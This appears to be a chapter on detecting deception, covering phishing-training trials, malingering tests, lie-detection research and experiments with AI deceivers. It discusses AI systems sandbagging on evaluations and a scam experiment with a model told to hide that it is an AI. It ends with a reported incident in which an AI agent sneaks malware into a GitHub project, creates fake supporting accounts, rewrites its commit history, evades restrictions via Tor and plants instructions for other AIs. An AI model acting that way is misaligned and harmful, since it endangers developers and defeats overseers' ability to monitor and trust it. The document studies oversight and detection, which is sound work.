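Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, avoided the problem of unread lessons by making training compulsory before the test. Among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, one group watched videos and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group was trained only after the study. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. 10.5% of trained staff and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.45).

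This result is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because the firm's compliance rules limited the control group to 462 people. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a click rate 2 points lower after training to one 3.5 points higher, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Training also seemed to help more with the hardest emails than with the easy ones. Rozema and Davis are cautious about this finding because the same company wrote both the training and the emails, and may have taught people to look for the signs it later planted.

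Their clearest finding is that click rates rose with the difficulty of the email, from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. They rated difficulty on the Phish Scale, a measure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that rates an email as harder if it contains fewer visible errors and resembles the recipient's normal work. The form of deception is the same at every level, but the sender of a hard email has left less for the reader to notice, so how well the missing premise holds depends partly on the deceiver.

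### Repeated attempts

In the first month of the San Diego trial, 9.7% of employees clicked on a phishing link. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. They weren't getting steadily worse, since a steady failure rate is enough to produce a rise like this. If someone has a probability *p* of falling for any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of falling for at least one of *n* attempts is

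1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The median failure rate per exercise was 10%, and eight attempts at that rate give 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

This figure is so close to the observed 56% partly by luck. Because a few emails were very effective, the average failure rate was nearer 12.7%. If attempts were independent, that rate would catch about two thirds of people. The actual figure was lower because the same people tended to click again. With independent attempts at the average rate, about 1.2% of employees would have clicked four or more times, but 3.5% did, including one person who clicked every time. Still, a small gullible minority can't account for the result, because more than half of the people who clicked did so only once, and hundreds avoided seven emails before falling for the eighth.

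By the same formula, if training cuts the failure rate from 10% to 8.3%, the chance of at least one failure in eight months drops from 57% to 50%. That reduction is worth having if the training costs little, but the remaining risk is still substantial.

Attackers can target many people as well as make many attempts. If 100 employees each have a 1.8% chance of falling for an email, and they decide independently, there is about an 84% chance that at least one will fall for it. A weak and familiar lure can therefore succeed against an organization even though it fails against nearly everyone in it.

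Repetition can also work against a deceiver. An attacker who needs one password can fail dozens of times and still succeed, but an AI system that keeps lying to its overseer gives her more chances to catch it, and one proven lie may change how she treats all its reports. She would need to prove the lie, though, because unaided judges would also suspect honest systems. The judges in the previous section flag 47% of lies and 39% of truths. If their verdicts were independent, they would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one of eight lies and a 98% chance of flagging at least one of eight honest reports.

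A group can also do better than its average member if one person's discovery protects the rest. Rozema and Davis looked at whether anyone reported an email to the security team before anyone clicked on it, which would give the team a chance to prevent harm. This happened in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the training group, although there were only 33 campaigns. Half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes. Users of the same AI model might protect each other in the same way, if someone who checks a log and finds that the model's report was false can quickly warn the others.

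### Whether it helps to have heard of a scam

Most people resist any one attempt. About 90% of the San Diego staff avoided the typical phishing email, and even the one about vacation policy failed with 69% of its recipients. These figures make the totals somewhat less alarming, as does the fact that people who click on a link don't always hand over a password. But people who don't click haven't necessarily detected the deception. At the financial firm, 10.4% of employees clicked and 9.6% reported the email, so at least 80% did neither. Some of them must have recognized it and moved on, while others may have been busy or uninterested in the subject.

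*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) offers better evidence that knowledge helps. The investor-education foundation of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, worked with the Better Business Bureau and Stanford University to survey 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Bureau. Of these, 47% had refused to engage with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. Only 9% of those who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't.

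If prior knowledge caused that whole difference, it would be far more effective than any of the phishing lessons. But people did not hear about scams at random, and well-known scams may also be easier to refuse. Only 3% of the people who reported a false demand for taxes lost money, compared with 47% of those who reported a fake online purchase. A fake online shop looks like a real one, but a call threatening arrest over unpaid tax is strange even to someone who has never heard of the scam.

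The sample also leaves out the most successful deceptions. Everyone in it had reported a scam, so they had all realized that it was one. People who still believe in the fake charity they gave to, or who blame the post for a parcel that never came, would not have reported a scam. Respondents were also describing the scams in hindsight. One victim wrote, "Looking back, it was so obvious that it was a scam", although it evidently wasn't obvious at the time.

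Among people who engaged but kept their money, 71% credited a feeling that something wasn't right, by far the most common explanation. Only 12% said they had known about that type of scam, and 26% had researched the offer. Knowledge seems to have mattered more at the start, since 30% of those who refused to engage already knew about the scam and 49% knew about scammers' methods in general. These figures come from people's own accounts of why they escaped, and people may give their instincts too much credit.

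The survey and the phishing trials may conflict less than they seem to, because they deal with knowledge at different levels of detail. The fake tax collector follows a fairly fixed script, so someone who has read about it already knows most of what the caller will say, and recognizing the kind is nearly the same as catching the case. Phishing training teaches a much broader form, which can arrive as a message about a suspended account one month and a dress code the next. Similarly, a monte player who has heard about the bent corner can still be fooled by the lipstick.

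Narrow knowledge therefore protects people best against deceivers who stick to the script. Con artists often do, because a working script is valuable and there are always new marks. But they can depart from it. In Las Vegas, Wilson needed only a compliment and a better parking space to get past a driver who knew the trick. A deceiver has even less reason to repeat the version people have heard about if it can rewrite its story for each target with almost no effort, as language models running romance scams can.

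## How a known form of deception can be made into a test

Psychologists who examine people for memory loss have long known that some of them are faking it. This knowledge did little to show them which ones, until they turned it into a test. Doing so takes four steps:

1. Work out a trace that the deception should leave and honest behaviour should not.
2. Arrange to observe that trace.
3. Set a threshold in advance, so that everyone knows which results count as a flag.
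4. Measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on cases where the truth is known from some other source.

Most lie detection methods do some of these steps well and skip or mishandle the others, which explains much about how they perform.

### Feigned memory loss

Someone suing over a car accident may get more money if the accident seems to have damaged their memory. In 1978, Robert Heaton and colleagues gave a long set of psychological tests to 16 people with real head injuries and 16 healthy volunteers who were faking one. Ten neuropsychologists then used the results to try to tell the two groups apart. Their accuracy ranged from chance to about 20% better than chance. Ten years later, David Faust and colleagues asked three children to fake brain damage on similar tests. Of the 42 neuropsychologists who reviewed the results, 93% found them abnormal, and none suggested that a child was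 faking. They worked from records without meeting the children, but they knew that faking exists.

A low score is a poor trace because it is also what an injured person gets. A better trace comes from a recognition test with two choices. The examiner shows the patient 50 drawings, then shows 50 pairs, each with one old drawing and one new one, and asks which drawing the patient has seen before. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and will get about 25 right. To do much worse than that, a person has to recognize the old drawings and avoid them. The probability that a guesser gets *k* or fewer right is

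P(*X* ≤ *k*) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, *k*)] / 2⁵⁰,

where C(50, *i*) is the number of ways to get exactly *i* right. For *k* = 17 this is about 1.6%, so a threshold of 17 would rarely accuse someone who had truly lost their memory.

But it would also miss most fakers, since few score below chance. The Test of Memory Malingering, which Tom Tombaugh published in the 1990s, instead uses a task that looks harder than it is. It asks people to recognize 50 simple drawings, which is very easy even for most people with brain injuries, so a faker who tries to look impaired tends to get too many wrong. The usual threshold is 45 out of 50 on the second attempt. In Tombaugh's research, 95% of patients without dementia reached it, but the figure fell to 91% when he included patients with dementia. The test is therefore more likely to mistake an honest person for a faker if that person has dementia,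 so an examiner has to know whether they do.

Sollman and Berry pooled research on several tests of this type in 2011 and found that, on average, they flagged 69% of fakers and 10% of honest patients. A faker is therefore 6.9 times as likely to be flagged as an honest patient. If 30% of an examiner's patients are faking, about 75% of her flags will be right, and if 5% are, about 27% will be. The tests do much better than clinical judgement did, and she can estimate how often a flag will be wrong.

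The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the rate at which the test catches fakers, because researchers can test patients who have nothing to gain by faking. Real fakers don't volunteer for studies, so researchers often use healthy people who have agreed to fake. These volunteers may be better or worse at faking than someone trying to win a lawsuit. A claimant who has read how the test works can also pass it by getting the easy items right.

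The same logic applies to an AI system that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. On 100 questions with four options each, a system that knows nothing should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score as low as 10 less than once in a thousand attempts, so such a score would be good evidence that either the system was avoiding correct answers or someone had mislabelled the answer sheet. But this method would miss a system that could score 90 and aims for 60, because 60 is well above chance. The system may also know to avoid scoring below chance, since its pretraining data is likely to include text about these tests.

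### Training people to look for signs

Training teaches judges to recognize a kind of deception but mostly leaves them to detect individual cases on their own. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 experiments and found that trained judges were more accurate than untrained ones by 0.33 standard deviations. The experiments used about 20 statements on average. If judges differ mainly by luck, the standard deviation of their scores on 20 statements is about 11 percentage points, so training would add roughly four points, or slightly less, to the 54% accuracy of unaided judges.

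The effect of training depends on what it teaches. Lessons about the content of a statement, such as how detailed and well ordered it is, had an effect of 0.65, or perhaps seven points. Lessons about demeanour and voice had an effect of 0.28. Feedback after each verdict on whether the judge was right had an effect of 0.19. Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect. The benefit was smaller in unpublished experiments (0.20) than in published ones (0.37), so published studies probably overstate it somewhat.

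Some of what looks like skill is a change in suspicion. Hauch and colleagues separated training that aimed to help judges spot lies from training that aimed to help them spot truths:

| Aim of the training | Effect on accuracy for lies | Effect on accuracy for truths |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting lies | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Spotting truths | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Judges seem to find more of whatever they have been told to look for. In two experiments that Hauch and colleagues describe, researchers taught people cues that don't work, and their verdicts still shifted towards lie or truth, depending on which the cues were supposed to reveal. Bias doesn't fully explain the table, since training in spotting truths also helped people spot lies. But because of this bias, a course that reports only how many more lies its graduates catch has left out half of the fourth step.

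Trainers can also teach people to look for a trace that barely exists. Micro-expressions are very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal a concealed emotion, and a commercial tool teaches people to recognize them. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this tool, a bogus course or no training. Those who used the tool judged videos no better than the others.

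Knowing how verbal cues relate to lying helps people very little, and it seems to help them recognize true statements more than false ones. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people how each of 17 verbal cues relates to lying. On average, participants got fewer than six right. Those who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they did not rate false statements as less credible (0.01).

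### Getting the speaker to produce the evidence

An interviewer can try to draw out signs of lying instead of waiting for them to appear. Lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so making an interview harder should strain liars more. The interviewer might ask for the story in reverse order, press the speaker to say more, or ask something a liar would not have prepared for, such as where everyone sat at a restaurant.

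Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of this approach, including 14 that compared it directly with standard interviewing. Total accuracy was 71% with the harder interviews and 56% with standard ones. Accuracy rose from 47% to 67% for lies and from 57% to 67% for truths. The 71% total can't be higher than both 67% rates if all three figures come from the same judgments, so the totals and the separate rates must draw on partly different data.

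Timothy Levine, whose truth-default theory came up earlier, and two co-authors raised further objections. *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* argues that the original analysis relied on unreliable data and on control groups that had done unusually badly. It also separates people's judgments of statements from classifications by statistical formulas, which the original analysis had combined. A formula may have been fitted to the same statements it classifies, so its accuracy doesn't show how well an interviewer would do. The reanalysis still found an advantage for the cognitive approach, but one "much smaller than previously claimed". Levine favours a rival approach to interviewing, which is a reason to read him carefully, but the complaint about mixing people with formulas seems right.

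This trace depends on human mental effort, and it isn't clear that telling a false story backwards is harder for a language model than telling a true one backwards.

Withholding evidence relies on a more reliable sign of deception, a contradiction between the suspect's account and the evidence. Suppose the police have a suspect's fingerprints from a stolen briefcase. If they say so at the start, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for having touched it. If they first ask him to describe his visit to the shop, he may well deny going near the briefcase, which contradicts the fingerprints. An innocent suspect who touched the briefcase has no reason to leave that out. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports an accuracy of 85% for this method, which Levine calls impressive. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees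 who had learned the method were also right about 85% of the time after interviewing mock suspects, compared with 56% for trainees who had not.

An overseer can test an agent for deception by withholding the log and asking which files it opened. She already knows from the log that the agent's report was wrong, but the answer may help her decide whether the agent will repeat a falsehood when it has access to the truth. The test works only when she has evidence to withhold, and it detects nothing if the agent checks its own records before answering.

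### Experts who ask their own questions

*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports the highest accuracy in this literature. In this line of research, people play a trivia game for money with a chance to cheat, and an interviewer then tries to work out whether they did. One expert was right in all 33 of his interviews. Five others, whom ScienceBlog describes as US federal agents with substantial experience of polygraphs and interrogation, questioned each person as they saw fit for 3 to 17 minutes. They were right in 87 of 89 interviews, or 97.8%.

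Luck can't account for this, because even with the small sample, the first expert's true accuracy on interviews of this kind is unlikely to be below about 89%. The result is also consistent with the finding that professionals are no better than students at judging recordings, because the students in this research did very well too. Those who watched tapes of the first expert's interviews were right 79.1% of the time, and those who watched the federal agents' interviews were right 93.6%. Most of the expertise must therefore lie in getting people to say revealing things, which a student can then recognize.

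It is much less certain that the result carries over to other lies. The interviewers knew what might have happened, where, and for what prize, and the question had a definite answer. They could also press for a confession, and anyone can judge a tape that contains one. Levine and colleagues call the first experiment a proof of concept. A year later, Social Science Space put the accuracy of expert questioning, done well, at up to 77%. Bond and DePaulo found that simply talking to the speaker doesn't help, so the benefit depends on the questions. The evidence comes from six experts and one kind of cheating, which is too little to tell how many people could learn to ask such questions.

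An AI agent is easy to question because an overseer can put the same question to fresh copies of it many times. But chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so an agent under pressure might admit to something it hadn't done. Until someone has measured how often honest agents confess, a confession is only a reason to check the log.

The best evidence that questioning can work outside the laboratory comes from airports. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) reports a randomized trial in which some security agents tested passengers' accounts of themselves, while others watched for suspicious behaviour. To test an account, an agent asks for something an honest passenger would know. For example, a man who says he teaches chemistry in Leeds should be able to say how he gets to work. The agents who tested accounts caught 66% of the passengers who were lying for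 the trial, compared with fewer than 5% for those who watched behaviour.

Nobody told the agents which passengers were lying, and liars were rare, as they would be on an ordinary day. If one passenger in 1,000 were lying and agents wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, they would stop about 15 honest passengers for every liar they caught.

### Scoring what people say

Content analysis uses the statement itself as the evidence. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a trained scorer checks a transcript for up to 19 features that are supposed to be more common in real memories than in invented ones, such as reported conversation, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. In Reality Monitoring, the scorer looks for descriptions of sights, sounds, places and times. In the verifiability approach, the scorer counts only details that somebody could check, such as a card payment or a named witness,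 but doesn't have to check them. An honest person should offer more of these details, since checking them would help clear her.

Computer programs do the same sort of work at scale. Researchers collect statements they believe to be true or false, convert the words into numbers, and train a model to separate the two. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of this research and pooled 3,653 models that had been tested on 97 datasets. On average they were right 74.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. This is the detector in the earlier example with 10,000 statements. Loconte and colleagues set it beside averages from other reviews:

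| Method | Average accuracy, if half the statements are lies |
|---|---|
| Counting types of word with a psychological dictionary | 55.2% |
| Verifiable details alone | 59.7% |
| Content analysis by hand | 70% |
| Interviews that raise mental load | 71% |
| Automated models | 74.4% |

Loconte and colleagues suggest that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75% accuracy, because such different methods end up in that range. By the earlier formula, that ceiling would mean a total variation distance of 0.4 to 0.5, so the words of liars and truth-tellers would overlap by at least half. Their inference is plausible but not secure, because the methods were tested on different statements and an average accuracy doesn't establish a maximum. Predicted accuracy was 62% for statements from in-person laboratory experiments and 80.5% for those from online experiments, so any ceiling depends on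 which lies people are telling.

The average is probably too high for practical use anyway:

- Accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it had trained on, and only 24% of models faced such a test. In some earlier studies, accuracy dropped to chance when a model moved from lies about opinions to lies about intentions.
- Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify. Many others relied on labels inferred from things like court verdicts or people's impressions.
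- A quarter of the reports used a well-known collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A model can separate these partly by learning how the two groups write.
- When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the models were right 83.6% of the time. Always naming the larger class would have scored 90%.

More sophisticated models helped surprisingly little. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse than traditional statistical models. The review's search for studies ended in March 2025, so this result may not apply to newer systems. The review also excluded lies told by language models. The traces in those lies might be weaker, because a model can invent a named witness or an exact time without effort and has no real memory of the event to draw details from.

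Methods that rely on human scorers have a further weakness at the third step. A scorer may count 11 of the 19 features but have no agreed rule for whether 11 is enough. Aldert Vrij, one of the main developers of these methods, has discussed whether lie-detection tools should have clear decision rules. Without such a rule, two scorers can give a statement the same total and reach opposite verdicts, and nobody can measure the error rates because the threshold varies.

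### Language models as lie judges

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, but the checking model may share the human tendency to believe what it reads. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) used three prompts to have eight models judge 200 hotel reviews from the collection just mentioned, half of them fake. In the main comparison, *reasoning* models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, called 59% of the reviews true, while models that answered directly called 71% true.

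The models behind those averages differed widely. Given a neutral question, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized 92% of the genuine reviews but only 33% of the fake ones. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, called 92.5% of the reviews true and was right 52.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3 caught 59% of the fakes when the question was neutral and 75% when the prompt mentioned that the review might be deceptive, with almost no loss of accuracy on genuine reviews. That simple reminder seems to have made o3 better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. All of these models are now old, though, and some may have seen the reviews in training, because the reviews have been public since 2011.

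A later paper, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), tested whether theories of how people deceive help language models detect deception. Four models judged 700 statements from five datasets, with and without access to the main academic writings on seven theories of deception. When they had access, they could look up relevant passages on one theory at a time before each verdict. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them.

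The theories changed how suspicious the models were but didn't help them tell who was lying. The models called 32% of statements true when given the verifiability approach and 88% when given Levine's own truth-default theory, so they had evidently absorbed what they read. The test was a little unfair to some of the theories, which concern faces and voices that a transcript leaves out, and to truth-default theory, which recommends outside evidence the models didn't have. An automated overseer that reads only reports would lack the same kinds of evidence.

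### When people overrule the detector

Even a good detector can lose its value when a person makes the final decision, as is usual when an accusation is serious. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and operations, along with a fictitious AI lie detector's verdicts and its level of confidence in each. Some participants were told that the detector was right 54% of the time, and others 89%.

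People followed the accurate detector more than the inaccurate one. But the more confident the detector was, the more they departed from its verdicts, especially when it said that someone was lying. Their involvement did not improve the verdicts and sometimes made them worse. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, a model was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

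Part of the effect of confidence could come from the scale, because an extreme score from a detector is further from a cautious person's answer than a middling one. The scale wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more than acquittals. Loconte and colleagues point to overconfidence in one's own judgement, the general presumption of honesty and the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Those consequences should be milder when the suspect is a coding agent, but nobody in this experiment judged one.

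People don't always resist an algorithm's accusations. In another experiment they describe, participants who had chosen to see the algorithm's verdict followed its accusations more readily than those who had been shown it automatically. Either way, the error rates that matter are those of the person and the detector together, so a company that has measured only its detector hasn't finished the fourth step. It could decide beforehand how to respond to a flag, for instance by always rerunning the tests when a report is flagged, so that nobody has to feel sure enough to accuse the agent.

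### Protection without identifying a lie

Some precautions, like refusing every game of three-card monte, don't require anyone to judge whether a particular statement is false. A company can refuse all changes to a supplier's bank details that arrive by email, and an overseer can refuse any request from an agent for an administrator's password. Both refuse honest requests as well as false ones, so a false request fails however convincing it is.

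If 100 of 10,000 requests are deceptive, refusing all 10,000 also turns away 9,900 honest ones, so the policy is worthwhile only if stopping one deception is worth more than granting 99 honest requests. Requests for passwords easily meet that condition, because an agent seldom needs one. Refusing all the code an agent writes would be absurd, because it would amount to not having the agent. Refusal also requires honest parties, such as a bank that puts links in its marketing emails, to change how they work.

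Deceivers will look for what a rule of this kind doesn't cover. An agent that can't ask for the password might ask a person to run a command that does the same thing. A rule that covers a narrower class is less of a burden but easier to get around.

The alternative is to accept requests but verify every one, for example by phoning the supplier on a number already on file or rerunning the tests on a machine the agent can't touch. At one minute per check, verifying 10,000 reports takes about 167 hours and finds up to 100 lies, which is at best 100 minutes of work per lie. If each check takes an engineer an hour, that rises to 100 hours per lie, and most companies will stop long before the end. Checking a random tenth of the reports cuts the work by 90% and gives an unbiased estimate of how common lies are, but it misses about 90 of the 100.

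Universal checking also depends on the quality of the check. *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) reports that, as of 2020, every passenger flying to the United States from another country on an American airline had to have a screening interview. At three minutes each, interviews for a flight of 300 passengers take 15 hours of staff time, and such measures last only as long as the public tolerates them. The airport trial suggests that interviewers who watch for nervous behaviour will catch very few liars.

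People also get worse at checking when there is little to find. CREST's *Detecting Rare Targets*, a guide from a British centre for research on security threats, explains that observers search less persistently when targets are rare, and often look straight at one without recognizing it. A reviewer whose last 500 reports were honest is likely to skim the next one. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. An overseer could similarly mix known false reports in with the real ones, to keep reviewers alert and measure the share they catch. Where a program can do the whole check, such as comparing a claim that the tests passed with the test server's record, rarity doesn't matter, because the program checks every report the same way.

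## How people have fared against deceptive AI systems

Almost everyone described so far was trying to catch a human liar. The evidence on people who face AI systems is newer and thinner. In the most useful experiment, a study of scams, few participants noticed that one of their new friends was a machine. Somebody detected the AI system's deception in every recorded incident from 2026, but undetected deceptions don't get recorded, so these incidents can't show how often people are fooled.

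### A week of texting

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger sends a text that seems meant for somebody else, apologizes, and keeps chatting. Over weeks or months the stranger becomes a close friend or romantic partner, then recommends a fake investment platform. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds, where trafficked people write many of the messages.

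Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and gaining their trust, which is repetitive, scripted work done by text message. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT daily. The workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. No insider described a scam that a language model ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper.

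To see whether a model could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers around a university for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told the volunteers that both partners were people. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

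The program combined two old forms of deception, a false identity and flattery. It posed as a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi and took a warm interest in whatever the participant said. The human partners had similar personas and followed the same general plan. A plain chatbot would have revealed itself by answering immediately in long, faultless paragraphs, so the researchers added software that made its texting look slower and more casual.

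On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. 46% of participants (roughly ten people) complied with the model's request, and 18% (roughly four) complied with the human partner's. With so few people, the strength of this result depends on how many complied with both partners. If all four who complied with the human partner also complied with the model, an exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. If one of those four turned the model down, it is about 0.07. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle from the human and a productivity tool from the model, and some participants may simply have preferred the productivity tool.

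The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger. On standard questionnaires, participants gave the model a higher overall trust score than the human partner (*p* = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feeling connected, while the gap in how reliable the partners seemed could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.076). Participants also sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

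### Doubts that passed

Some participants wondered whether the model was human, usually because its answers showed so much knowledge, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One became suspicious because the answers were so kind and asked whether the partner was using AI to write them. The model replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. The model also made mistakes that look obvious in hindsight, such as forgetting someone's name or introducing itself a second time, but participants overlooked them when it apologized for being forgetful.

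After the week, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been a language model. Twenty of the 22 participants then correctly identified it.

Gressel and colleagues think hindsight bias is the most likely explanation, because it made oddities seem like clear signs of an AI. That may well explain why the signs felt obvious afterwards, but it can't explain why people picked the right partner. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, with about a 6 in 100,000 chance of 20 or more. The two partners must have differed in ways that participants could see, so the missing premise held here. The participants had no reason to use that difference during the week.

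The reveal also made the task much easier, because participants now knew that exactly one partner was a machine and could compare the two. Someone with a single new friend online has neither advantage, and might do far worse if asked out of the blue whether the friend is real. The result fits Levine's view that people don't consider deception until something prompts them. It fits Street's view about as well, because researchers had vouched for both partners, and believing them was a sensible use of context.

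Asking the partner directly is a poor way to detect an AI. Gressel and colleagues asked each of three commercial models running the scam persona five versions of the question "Are you an AI?", 20 times per version. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. A human would also have said no, so a denial doesn't help to tell an AI from a human.

The experiment allowed only text, so it did not test whether a video call would be a better check. Real scam crews routinely stage short "verification" calls with face-swapping software, so the target relies on a check that the scammers control. Gressel and colleagues suggest asking the conversation partner to do something that people still do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial tasks. This could work for a while, though those tasks keep changing.

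Automated filters did no better. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, along with other scams and ordinary chats, and ran them through filters that AI companies offer to developers. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the online shopping scams. It flagged only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, each time because of a harmless message. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, also because of harmless messages, including a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness that it classed as harassment.

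This test is slightly unfair, since the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, and two of the three filters are meant to detect abuse and toxicity rather than fraud. But it does show why these scams are hard to detect: each message reads like one from a kind friend, and the only lie is about who is writing it and why. Gressel and colleagues would prefer a monitor that follows the whole conversation and looks for intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to money. A test could use that pattern, although the turn to money may come too late to protect the victim.

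The few participants came from a university and had agreed to keep chatting, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, so the comparison may make the model look better than it would against real scammers. However, the models are now old, and newer ones may have other advantages over human liars, because Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, found a language model better than people at making lies read as true.

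The model in this experiment was also instructed to deceive, so the experiment tests how well people resist a capable deceiver. It provides no evidence of how often a model deceives without being told to.

### The student and the fake supporters

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how much damage AI systems could do, reported a case of deception that no one had instructed. In July 2026 it was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and a volunteer *maintainer* decides whether to accept it.

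Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his record. He noticed that a change to the network scanning program myNetwork, proposed by a user called miraholt31, would secretly install malware, and he posted a warning on the project's page. His interview with Reuters appears in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

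What followed would have looked familiar at a three-card monte table:

1. The agent replied as miraholt31 that the change was harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes one of its complaints: "I don't think your warning is fair".
2. It created another identity to take its side. Demir found himself facing two users who explained in detail why he was wrong.
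3. It rewrote the history of its code to remove the evidence and said the malware had got in by accident, as The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported. It timed further endorsements so that they would look independent.
4. It considered starting again under a fresh identity.

Demir did not back down. AISI reports that a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment, and that a human maintainer refused to approve it. Both Demir and the maintainer probably deserve some credit, though AISI's summary gives most of it to the maintainer, while SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* gives it to Demir for warning the maintainer.

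Unlike a three-card monte player, who can't turn the cards over, Demir could read the code. The attack would work only if the project accepted code containing the malware, so the agent could argue about the code and tidy up afterwards, but it couldn't hide the code from anyone who wanted to look. Its fake supporters could offer only their word against what the code showed.

The attack's familiar form also helped people catch it. Hiding malware in a project that other people rely on is a known kind of attack, and an unrequested change from a stranger is a sensible place to look for it. This case is some evidence that human-style AI deception is easier to catch.

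Demir caught only one of two deceptions. He worked out that miraholt31 was lying about the code, but he thought miraholt31 was a human hacker until AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. The deception was so recognizably human that he mistook an AI for a person. That mistake didn't matter for rejecting the code, but it would have mattered a good deal to anyone who needed to know that a government laboratory's agent was loose on the internet.

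### How the laboratory found out

AISI, the overseer here, had far more information than Demir did, including a full record of what the agents had done, but nobody was reading that record as the test ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

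They then went through all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. As far as AISI's account shows, the alert had pointed to a single test system, and staff found the rest only because, knowing there was something to find, they went through all the logs.

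AISI attributes the outcome partly to good security practice and human judgement, and says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It plans to add monitoring of evaluations as they run. The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people, to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. The direct messages and files were an ordinary con, but someone who knew only human tricks might not think to look for instructions hidden for AI systems.

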